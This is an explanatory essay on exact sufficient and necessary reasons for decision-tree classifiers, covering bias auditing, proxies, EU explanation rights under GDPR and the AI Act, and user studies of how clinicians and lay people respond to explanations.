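With an exact reason, a doctor knows when she can stop checking. Once she has confirmed that Ben has no cough and has white patches, no other finding can change the tree's output. If his explanation is "no cough, with probability 3/4", the other findings may still change the output. That explanation also leaves out his normal glands, which made a strep diagnosis less likely.

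Reasons for different diagnoses can also conflict. With δ at 3/4 and equally likely findings, {no cough} is a sufficient reason for Ana's strep diagnosis. For a patient with a fever but none of the other three findings, the tree diagnoses flu, and {fever, no white patches} is a sufficient reason for that diagnosis, with the same probability. A patient who has a fever but neither a cough nor white patches fits both reasons. Her diagnosis depends on her glands, which neither reason includes. Two exact reasons for different diagnoses can never fit the same possible patient.

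A probabilistic reason is also harder to refute. An exact reason, or a constraint behind it, must be wrong if even one patient has all the findings in the reason but gets another diagnosis. A reason with a threshold of 3/4 allows for some such patients, so the clinic would need many comparable cases to discover that the probability was wrong.

The number is the share of patients with the listed findings who would get the same diagnosis as Ana, in whatever population the program assumed. It is easy to mistake for the chance that Ana has strep, or for the chance that the tree will diagnose strep in her, which is 100%. A clinic that uses such reasons should therefore state the threshold and the population, and keep the exact reason available for anyone who wants to challenge the diagnosis.

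## What do these reasons reveal to a patient, a clinician or an auditor?

Anyone who wants to challenge a diagnosis needs to know which findings it depends on. The complete reason contains this information, while a path through the tree gives only part of it and the diagnosis alone gives none.

### "Even if" and "because"

The tree would diagnose strep in Ana even if her glands were not swollen, because she has no cough and has white patches. Darwiche and Hirth also define "because" without "even if". A tree makes a decision "because" of a set of findings only if that set is the complete reason for the decision, which requires the decision to have a single sufficient reason. The tree diagnoses strep in Ben because he has no cough and has white patches, which is the only sufficient reason for his diagnosis. Ana's diagnosis has two sufficient reasons, so no "because" statement without "even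 if" is true of her.

In an "even if" statement, the findings after "because" must form the complete reason once the others have changed, and the patient must already have had them before the change. There are fifteen ways to change one or more of Ana's four findings, and five of them leave the diagnosis at strep:

| Even if Ana had ... | the tree would diagnose strep because she has ... |
|---|---|
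| no swollen glands | no cough and white patches |
| no swollen glands and no fever | no cough and white patches |
| no white patches | no cough and swollen glands |
| no white patches and no fever | no cough and swollen glands |
| no fever | (no single set, since both sufficient reasons still hold) |

The requirement that the patient already had the findings excludes cases where the diagnosis stays the same for a new reason. For example, the tree diagnoses flu in a patient with a cough, a fever, swollen glands and no white patches. It would also diagnose flu if she had neither the cough nor the swollen glands, but the complete reason would then be "fever AND no swollen glands AND no white patches". She has swollen glands now, so her present findings don't explain why the diagnosis would stay the same.

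Necessary reasons show which changes would change a decision, and "even if" statements show which would not. In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, Jackie is a college applicant who failed the entrance exam and has low grades. The classifier would reject her even with high grades because she failed the exam, so she has no reason to work on her grades first. A doctor can similarly use these statements to decide what to recheck. Re-examining only Ana's glands, or only her tonsils, can't change the tree's output, but asking again about her cough might.

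### Does the decision depend on something it shouldn't?

An auditor can use the complete reason to look for bias. Darwiche and Hirth call a feature *protected* if a decision should not depend on it, such as gender or ethnicity. A decision, even one in someone's favour, is biased if changing only protected features could change it.

Their first theorem states that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected feature. If one sufficient reason contains none, it still holds however we change the protected features, so the decision can't change and isn't biased. Conversely, if no change to the protected features can alter the decision, the other findings guarantee it by themselves, so they include a sufficient reason without any protected feature.

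The paper illustrates this with a classifier that admits applicants with good grades if they passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected attributes. All five applicants in the table have good grades.

| Applicant | Exam | Male | Rich hometown | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | failed | yes | yes | admit | {good grades, male}; {good grades, rich hometown} | yes |
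| Scott | failed | yes | no | admit | {good grades, male} | yes |
| Heather | failed | no | yes | admit | {good grades, rich hometown} | yes |
| Nancy | failed | no | no | reject | {failed exam, not male, no rich hometown} | yes |
| Lisa | passed | no | yes | admit | {good grades, passed exam}; {good grades, rich hometown} | no |

Bob's two reasons contain different protected features, which the theorem allows. If we change only his hometown, his findings match Scott's, and the classifier still admits him. If we change only his sex, his findings match Heather's, and it still admits him. If we change both, his findings match Nancy's, and it rejects him. An auditor who varied one protected feature at a time would wrongly clear the decision.

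The auditor can use the complete reason to check a decision for bias without listing the sufficient reasons. She sets every protected finding to false and every other finding to true, and the decision is biased if the complete reason becomes false. Bob's complete reason, good grades AND (male OR rich hometown), becomes false because male and rich hometown are both protected, so his admission is biased. Lisa's, good grades AND (passed exam OR rich hometown), stays true, so her admission is not biased.

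The link between sufficient and necessary reasons gives an equivalent test. A decision is biased exactly when at least one of its necessary reasons contains only protected features. Bob's necessary reasons are {good grades} and {male, rich hometown}, and the second contains only protected features, so the decision is biased. This test also shows the auditor which protected features have to change together.

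### From one decision to the whole classifier

The decision to admit Lisa is unbiased, since the classifier would have admitted her whatever her sex and hometown. But her second sufficient reason, {good grades, rich hometown}, includes a protected feature, which proves that the classifier makes a biased decision about someone else. Darwiche and Hirth's second theorem states that a classifier makes at least one biased decision exactly when a protected feature occurs in a sufficient reason for at least one of its decisions.

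The proof relies on sufficient reasons being minimal. If good grades alone guaranteed admission, the reason would not include the hometown. So the classifier must reject some applicant with good grades. That applicant can't come from a rich hometown, because good grades and a rich hometown together guarantee admission. The classifier would therefore admit the same applicant if they came from a rich hometown. Nancy and Heather are such a pair, differing only in hometown but receiving different decisions.

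An auditor who has the whole tree can find biased decisions more directly than with the theorem, by comparing each pair of leaves with different classes and checking whether their paths conflict only on protected features. If so, two people who differ only in those features can get different decisions. The theorem is more useful to an outsider, such as an ombudsman who receives one complaint with its explanation and has no access to the model. Some cases are less informative than Lisa's. An applicant with poor grades who passed the exam has a single sufficient reason for rejection, {poor grades}, from which the ombudsman learns nothing about how the classifier uses sex or hometown.

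### What an incomplete list hides

Both theorems refer to *all* the sufficient reasons, but many programs return only some of them. If a program gave only {good grades, passed exam} as the reason for Lisa's admission, the auditor would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Darwiche and Hirth found the same weakness in an earlier algorithm based on *covers*, which are lists of prime implicants that are together equivalent to the class formula but may leave some out. Their example is a classifier that says yes if X and Z are true, or if Y is true and Z is false. An instance where all three are true has two sufficient reasons, {X, Z} and {X, Y}. The algorithm may miss {X, Y}, because the formula doesn't need it. The auditor can then go wrong in two ways:

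- If Z is protected, the only reason on her list contains a protected feature, so she concludes that the decision is biased. The missing reason shows that it isn't.
- If Y is protected, the only reason on her list looks harmless. The missing reason would have proved that the classifier is biased.

An auditor needs only one sufficient reason without protected features to show that a decision is unbiased, and only one with a protected feature to show that the classifier is biased. To prove that the decision is biased, or that it gives no evidence of bias in the classifier, the auditor needs all the sufficient reasons or the complete reason. Some decisions have millions of sufficient reasons, so the complete reason is usually the only practical choice.

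### Proxies

The bias test covers only the features on the auditor's list. Suppose the college replaces hometown with private schooling in the classifier. Bob's second reason becomes {good grades, private school}, which contains no protected feature. If most private-school pupils come from rich hometowns, admissions will hardly change, but no decision will count as biased on hometown any more. A developer can therefore pass the test for any feature by deleting it and keeping a close substitute.

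Constraints can help if the proxy is perfect. If private schooling and a rich hometown always went together, and the program were given this as a constraint, {good grades, rich hometown} would reappear as a sufficient reason. But real proxies have exceptions, and one private-school pupil from a poor town, or one state-school pupil from a rich one, makes that constraint false. Finding imperfect proxies requires statistics about who gets which decision, and a formula for one decision doesn't contain them. The auditor can also add suspected proxies to the list of protected features. Darwiche and Hirth give zip code as an example of a protected feature.

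The test can also be too strict for medicine. A diagnostic tree may use age or sex because a disease is more common in one group, and its decisions could then count as biased under this definition. The theorems establish that a decision depends on a feature, but the people who draw up the list of protected features have to decide whether it should.

### Faithful reasons for bad diagnoses

A more general objection is that an exact reason can make a bad model look well founded. Ben's reason describes the tree correctly, but he probably doesn't have strep, and he may well take "guarantees the diagnosis" to mean that he does. A company that has trained many trees of similar accuracy could even choose the one whose reasons sound best.

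But a sufficient reason is also a general rule that doctors can dispute. Ben's reason implies that the tree will diagnose strep in *everyone* with white patches and no cough. A doctor who knows the evidence on sore throats can see that it doesn't justify this rule, which she couldn't see from the diagnosis alone. The objection is therefore strongest when nobody compares the reasons with medical knowledge.

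Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, propose a systematic way to make this comparison. They start from critical symptoms, findings that doctors treat as enough for a positive diagnosis. For each patient with these symptoms, they check that the model's diagnosis is positive, then look for a sufficient reason that leaves the critical symptoms out. If there is one, the model could have reached its diagnosis without those symptoms, and the researchers count the case as misaligned.

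The experiments used three kinds of model: a single-layer neural network, logistic regression, and a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). None of them is a decision tree, but the definitions apply to any classifier. The data came from 569 breast tumours, 303 heart patients, and 1,242 people in a survey about mental health in the technology industry.

No clinicians supplied the critical symptoms. The researchers instead searched the training data for combinations of findings that never occurred with a negative diagnosis:

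| Dataset | Combination treated as critical | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | few concave points on the cell nuclei, low texture value | 180 | SGD aligned in about 14% of cases, the other models in fewer |
| Heart disease | woman, typical angina, no major vessels coloured by fluoroscopy | 37 | SGD misaligned in under 6% of cases, the neural network in about 14% |
| Mental health | a combination of five answers | 16 | not tested because there were too few cases |

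All the models gave every critical case a positive diagnosis, so checking only their answers would have revealed no problem. The results differ greatly between the two diseases but not among the heart-disease models, where 6% and 14% of the 37 cases are about two patients and five. Sonna and Grastien suggest that the heart models did better because their dataset's cut-off points were based on medical knowledge, whereas the breast-cancer cut-offs were medians, but they did not test this thoroughly.

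The strict definition of alignment is also questionable, because it requires every sufficient reason to contain the critical symptoms. Suppose doctors treated "no cough and white patches" as critical for strep. Ben's diagnosis would be aligned, but Ana's would not, because she has more evidence of strep than Ben and one of her sufficient reasons, {no cough, swollen glands}, leaves out her white patches. The procedure used in the experiments is more lenient. It removes all the critical findings at once, and Ana's diagnosis would pass because her swollen glands and fever don't guarantee any diagnosis by themselves. Sonna and Grastien recognize the problem and propose a looser definition, which requires at least one sufficient reason to contain the critical symptoms.

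The breast-cancer rule appears to be reversed, which is a more serious problem. Concave points are indentations in the outline of a cell nucleus, and they are typical of malignant tumours, but the rule treats having few of them as proof of cancer. Sonna and Grastien count 357 positive diagnoses, whereas the standard version of this dataset has 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones. The labels are probably reversed, in which case the "critical symptoms" are signs of a benign tumour. The heart rule may be reversed too, since having no coloured vessels usually points away from heart disease. The percentages still measure how often the models depend on these combinations, but they are not evidence about whether the models agree with doctors.

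The mistake, if it is one, also supports the case for explicit reasons. Reversed labels don't lower a model's accuracy, because it learns them just as well. But a pathologist who read the rule "few concave points, therefore cancer" would notice the reversal at once. Readers can inspect the mental-health results in the same way. The models were supposed to predict who had sought treatment, and the most influential answer was US citizenship for two of them and medical coverage for the third. Neither is a symptom, though both may well predict who gets treatment.

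### The right to an explanation in data protection law

In Europe, some people have a legal right to an explanation. The leading case on what that explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

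The Court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They need to understand the reasons for a decision to express their view on it and contest it properly. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must be given even if the system is complex. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. For a credit profile like this one, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

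Companies can't refuse access just by claiming a trade secret. They have to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. The ruling overrides an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases.

This right covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It does not cover a doctor's decision that treats the tree's output as one opinion among several. But a decision can still be covered even if a human signs it. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The same might apply to a clinic that nearly always follows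 its tree, although that case was about credit, not medicine.

### Does the AI Act cover diagnoses?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. A person can ask the organization that used the AI system to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so a doctor's involvement doesn't remove the right. The article applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and only where no other EU law already provides the right.

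Diagnosis is not on that list. The nearest entry is emergency triage, which the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page limit to systems that prioritize patients "without performing clinical assessment" or diagnostic functions. The page also includes systems that assess who is eligible for healthcare services. A tree used to decide who is seen first in an emergency department, or who may have a publicly funded mammogram, would therefore be covered, but the sore-throat tree would not. Diagnostic software can still be high-risk as a medical device, but under Annex I, which Article 86 doesn't mention.

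The dates are complicated because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act in July 2026:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General date, including Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification and duties for high-risk systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and duties for high-risk systems in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
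| Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Article 86 was not postponed, so as of December 2026 it formally applies. Its practical effect is uncertain because the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A hospital could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet, and a patient could reply that legislators postponed three named sections of the Act but not Article 86. Systems already in use when the classification rules take effect are also largely exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities.

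### Would these reasons satisfy the law?

Necessary reasons are close to what the Court of Justice suggested, since they describe which changes to the data would have led to a different result. General necessary reasons fit even better when the data are numbers. For the 42-year-old with a BMI of 28, "any BMI below 25 would have led to a no" conveys the *extent* of the change, which "a different BMI" leaves out.

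Sufficient reasons meet the demand for brevity. Under the ruling, a path of 40 tests would probably fail because it describes every step, and the complete reason for a tree with thousands of nodes would probably fail because it is a complex formula. A sufficient reason with five or six findings is much easier to take in. Both kinds of reason also describe the procedure "actually applied" in the sense that they are exactly true of the tree, which an approximate explanation isn't guaranteed to be.

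The two kinds of reason also show what a successful challenge would require. The consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. If Ana thinks the clinic recorded her findings wrongly, she has to show that every finding in one of her necessary reasons is wrong. She can do this by showing either that she does have a cough or that both her glands and her tonsils are normal.

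But the reasons don't cover everything the law requires. The Court also requires that people can understand which of their data the system used. Ben's sufficient reason leaves out his glands, although the tree tested them, so the clinic should also give him a list of the data. Article 86 requires an account of the system's role in the procedure, and a patient can't learn from a formula whether the triage nurse followed the tree, overruled it or never looked at it. If the dispute is about how good the tree is, the clinic needs evidence of its accuracy, which the reasons don't include.

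### Could people use the reasons to cheat?

People who learn from an explanation how to get a different result also learn what to lie about. Suppose a patient has a cough, a fever and white patches but no swollen glands, and the tree diagnoses flu. She wanted antibiotics, which doctors prescribe for strep but not for flu. The targeted necessary reason for "Why not strep?" is {cough}. On her next visit she can say that she hasn't been coughing, and the tree will diagnose strep. Exact reasons make this easier than vague ones because the change is certain to work if her other findings stay the same.

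These reasons can also reveal a lot about the model. Ana's complete reason is the same as the strep formula, so a clinic that gave it to her would disclose the tree's entire rule for strep. Ben's would disclose only part of that rule. In a large tree, one explanation reveals much less, but people can combine their explanations to learn more.

How serious this is depends on which findings people can fake. White patches are hard to fake, a thermometer can check a fever, and a cough is easy to deny in a short consultation. The clinic can verify what patients report or, where possible, choose a sufficient reason that relies only on measurements. Strep has no such reason, because every sufficient reason for it includes "no cough". Listening to the patient's chest is a better remedy there than keeping the rule secret, which would also prevent honest patients from correcting a mistake. People can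 also change in response to an explanation without cheating. For example, a college applicant who learns that the entrance exam was decisive and then passes it has done what the college wanted.

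## Do people understand these explanations and decide better with them?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether clinicians or lay people understand exact sufficient or necessary reasons, or make better decisions with them. A proof can establish that such a reason is true of the tree, but not that Ana understands it or that her doctor decides better with it. The nearest evidence comes from studies of looser explanations. Participants in these studies often wanted to know what would change a decision, but researchers rarely measured whether participants decided better.

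### People usually have an alternative in mind

Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that an everyday "Why?" usually means "Why this instead of that?" Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a framework for giving students feedback, points out that explanations rarely mention the foil. Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences, which explainable AI researchers often cite, also describes explanation as a kind of conversation.

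If this theory is right, Ana's "Why strep?" is short for "Why strep and not flu?", because she has a fever and expected flu. A targeted necessary reason should then satisfy her more than a list of findings that guarantee strep. But if she had expected strep all along, she wouldn't need an answer about flu. If the clinic wrongly guessed that she expected a cold, it would explain why she has strep and not a cold, which isn't what she asked.

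### What people ask about a decision tree

*Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments. In the first, 41 people played the director of a childcare centre and 42 played a telephone company's sales representative. They guessed what would happen to an applicant or a customer, saw the tree's prediction and compared two explanations of it. One was the path explanation. The other began with a fact that might have led them to expect a different outcome, such as that children who already have good childcare are more likely to go on the waiting list than to get a priority place (54% against 11%). It then explained that such children are almost certain to get a priority place if their health is average and their parents' employment is challenging.

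For the childcare tree, participants preferred the longer explanation in 112 comparisons and the path in 45. For the telephone tree, they preferred the longer explanation in 117 and the path in 78. In the remaining comparisons they liked both equally or neither. Surprise affected these preferences, as the theory predicts. With the telephone tree, people preferred the longer explanation only when they had expected a different outcome. With the childcare tree, they preferred the longer explanation either way, but those who had guessed correctly found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in it than in the path.

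In the second experiment, 89 people pretended to be patients whom a tree had classified as at high or low risk of heart disease. Each read the path explanation and then chose at least three follow-up questions from a list of six. When their goal was to understand the system or to change its prediction, they most often chose to ask which changes would lead to a different prediction. When their goal was to keep the prediction, they most often chose to ask which changes would leave it the same, and the question about changes that would lead to a different prediction came second.

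The answers to the most popular question are close to targeted necessary reasons. For each leaf with the other class, the program collects the patient's findings that conflict with the path to that leaf, much like the leaf-by-leaf method. For one 57-year-old man at high risk, it found that the tree would output low risk if his total cholesterol changed from high to any other value, or if his HDL ("good") cholesterol changed from borderline to optimal. Each of these is a necessary reason with a single finding, together with the new values that would change the tree's output. The list is incomplete because the program skips paths that would require a different age or sex.

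Participants rated these answers highly for changing the prediction and fairly well for the other two goals. They were less interested in the question "Why wasn't I given a different prediction?", which ranked third, fourth and last for the three goals. They may have cared less about why the tree didn't give a different prediction than about how to get one. But each goal came with a different patient, so the patient's details may also have affected their choices. The ratings are opinions, and don't show whether anyone could have predicted the tree's output for the next patient.

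### Eight physicians and three kinds of explanation

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments. The task was to determine whether a patient had briefly lost consciousness because of an epileptic seizure, a psychogenic seizure (one with a psychological cause) or syncope (ordinary fainting). The table paraphrases the explanations for a patient with syncope and gives the exact reason that each format most resembles.

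| Format | Example | Nearest exact reason |
|---|---|---|
| Important features | Syncope is very likely because the episodes happen only while standing or walking, and lying down can help. | sufficient reason for syncope |
| Counterfactual | An epileptic seizure would be most likely if the EEG (a recording of brain activity) showed signs of epilepsy and the episodes didn't start only while standing or walking. | targeted necessary reason, with the new values |
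| Ruling out | An epileptic seizure is unlikely because there were no clear triggers and the EEG shows no signs of epilepsy. | sufficient reason for "not an epileptic seizure" |

The resemblance is loose because the model was a Bayesian network with 36 features, and standard approximate methods picked out the findings. Each sentence had exactly two findings, whether or not two were enough to guarantee the model's output. If medical experts didn't consider the most influential features relevant, the researchers substituted less influential ones that the experts did consider relevant.

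The physicians read ten real cases. For each, they gave their own diagnosis and explained it before seeing the three computer-generated explanations. They rated how comprehensible, plausible and complete each explanation was, and said whether they would use something similar with a colleague. They rated the important features format highest for comprehensibility and plausibility. None of the formats was rated highly for completeness, and most of the physicians would not have used any of them with a colleague.

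The one format that ignored the alternatives did best, but this is weaker evidence against the contrastive theory than it seems, because the physicians had little need for a contrast. In eight of the ten cases, all of them had already made the correct diagnosis. They didn't object to ruling out other diagnoses in general, since they often did so when they explained a case in their own words. The problem may have been the specific reasons the computer gave. In the example above, it ruled out an epileptic seizure partly because there were no clear triggers, while one physician's own explanation of the same case listed triggers as evidence.

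In interviews afterwards, the physicians objected that nobody had told them how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked getting the same three formats for every case, however easy or hard. Exact reasons would remove doubt about whether an explanation is true of the model, but not about whether the model is right.

The study can't show whether explanations improve diagnoses, because the physicians made their diagnoses before seeing the explanations. Eight people are also too few to settle which format is best, particularly since they were experienced in this kind of diagnosis and had little experience with AI.

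### Contrastive answers from software agents

A larger experiment tested contrastive answers directly, though not for classifiers. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you do that?" has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee and that a colleague, Ann, was not in her office. The answer to "Why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts: the agent had a card, and it preferred using its own. In simulations, the full answers grew longer while the contrastive ones stayed about the same length.

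Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none. Winikoff analysed 104 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

At the end, all participants compared both kinds of explanation. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants had never considered tossing as an alternative. Ana would have the same problem if the clinic answered "Why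 not a cold?" when she was wondering about flu. Letting people name the alternative themselves would solve this.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But people who received no explanation were in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ significantly from either group. In two scenarios, they were more confident than the full-explanation group that the system had done the right thing. Participants felt that they understood the system better with contrastive explanations in only one of six scenarios, and the study did not test their actual understanding.

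These results support short answers to a specific "why not?" question. They don't show that necessary reasons work, because the agent's contrastive answers contain the facts and preferences behind its choice rather than changes that would have led to a different choice. The full explanations were not minimal, so people's reactions to them are a poor guide to how they would react to sufficient reasons.

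### Are necessary reasons easier to take in?

Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people better than sufficient ones because they are more compact. They did not test this with participants, but based their argument on cognitive science research that finds people prefer short explanations. They also use their own definitions of both terms, in which *every* change to a necessary reason alters the class and a sufficient reason consists of new values.

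In the example of where to take a friend, the suggestion on a hot day is the beach. The necessary reason {hot} covers every alternative at once, because any other temperature would change the suggestion. Sufficient reasons have to cover the alternatives separately, and the global version of the definition gives eight such reasons. That count exaggerates the difference, because six of the eight are complete descriptions of mild or freezing days. If the definition required minimal sets, only {mild} and {freezing} would remain.

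The advantage disappears when features have only two values. "If you had not had no cough" is no more compact than "if you had had a cough", and Ana has ten reasons of each kind under their local definitions. They also acknowledge that necessary reasons, as they define them, may not exist.

Necessary reasons like those of Ignatiev and colleagues guarantee only that *some* change to the named features would alter the decision. Amgoud and Cooper call such reasons "of no use to a human user" when features have more than two values. That is too harsh, since a program can add the values that would alter the decision, as Maruf and colleagues' program did for cholesterol. Amgoud and Cooper themselves cite the psychologist Ruth Byrne's argument that people often prefer explanations that show them how to get a better outcome.

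### Reading more into a reason than it contains

*Beyond Attribution* (2024) comes closer to measuring whether people can use an explanation, rather than whether they like it. In its test, 18 graduate students used explanations to reason about an image-recognition model's behaviour. Their predictions were 8.1% more precise with sufficient conditions, and 14.2% more precise with counterfactuals, than with scores for the importance of different parts of the image. This is encouraging for both kinds of reason, but the sample was small, and the sufficient conditions came from an extension of Anchor, so they may not have been exact.

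People can also misread a true explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people faithful explanations of a decision tree or a logistic regression model. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open. Feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary were easier to understand than counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure, but they also misled people more. People who read too much into an explanation tended to be overconfident about it.

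People can make this kind of mistake even when the explanation is exact. If Ana hears only the sufficient reason {no cough, swollen glands}, she may well conclude that normal glands would change the diagnosis. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating what an explanation leaves open and adding complementary ones. Also giving Ana the necessary reason {swollen glands, white patches} would correct her mistake.

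The design of an experiment in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) could be used to test exact reasons directly. Participants study examples of cacti with logical explanations, then classify six new ones without help. Depending on the group, the explanations are complete, leave out irrelevant details, group details together, or do both. A version with patients instead of cacti could give one group path explanations, another sufficient reasons and a third general reasons. Participants' answers on new patients would show what they had learned about the tree.

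### How long, and which one?

The evidence on whether people prefer short or long explanations is mixed. Amgoud and Cooper cite evidence that people prefer concise explanations, whereas Maruf and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Tania Lombrozo for the finding that people generally prefer longer ones, especially with jargon. In Maruf and colleagues' first experiment, the more popular explanations averaged 60 words and the paths averaged 29 words, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of content. Liedeker and colleagues chose two findings per explanation because earlier studies had found this reasonable, but their physicians considered the resulting explanations incomplete. Some wanted more information, while others worried about having too much to take in.

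A clinic can't freely shorten an exact reason, because leaving out a finding breaks the guarantee. Necessary reasons were typically much shorter than sufficient ones in Audemard and colleagues' trees, which puts them closer to the length of the explanations that people tried out in these studies. Nobody seems to have tested whether a physician can use a guarantee with 20 conditions.

When a decision has thousands of reasons, someone also has to choose which to show. Xuan and colleagues report that, in an earlier study by Bove and colleagues, giving people several counterfactual examples improved their understanding and satisfaction. But people may not want to look at many. In Maruf and colleagues' second experiment, participants had to ask three follow-up questions for each patient, and they asked a fourth only 5% of the time. Most patients may not read more than about two or three well-chosen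 reasons.

The physicians suggested adapting explanations to the difficulty of the case and giving less experienced doctors more detail. A program could also give priority to reasons that contain only findings doctors consider relevant. This would make the explanations more plausible, but it could hide another reason that relies on a medically irrelevant finding.

### Trusting the tree too much

An explanation is harmful if it persuades a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. In the childcare experiment, the longer explanations raised people's willingness to act on the prediction from 3.23 to 3.56 out of 5, and people who felt they understood the system better were also more willing. The tree was right in about 93% of test cases, so if an explanation makes people more willing to act on every prediction, they will also act on more of the wrong ones.

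Explanations can also make people less likely to follow a system's recommendation, as they did in a study by Kaptein and colleagues that Winikoff cites. A change in trust is an improvement only if it makes people better at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, and none of the three main experiments here measured that.

An experiment to measure it would need to include cases like Ben's, in which the tree is probably wrong. One group of doctors could see only the diagnosis of strep, while three other groups also saw either the path, the sufficient reason {no cough, white patches}, or his necessary reasons. A useful explanation would lead more doctors to overrule the tree for Ben, or at least order a throat swab, without making them overrule it more often when it was right. An exact reason might make doctors more sceptical of the diagnosis or more confident in it, and only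 an experiment can show which effect is stronger.
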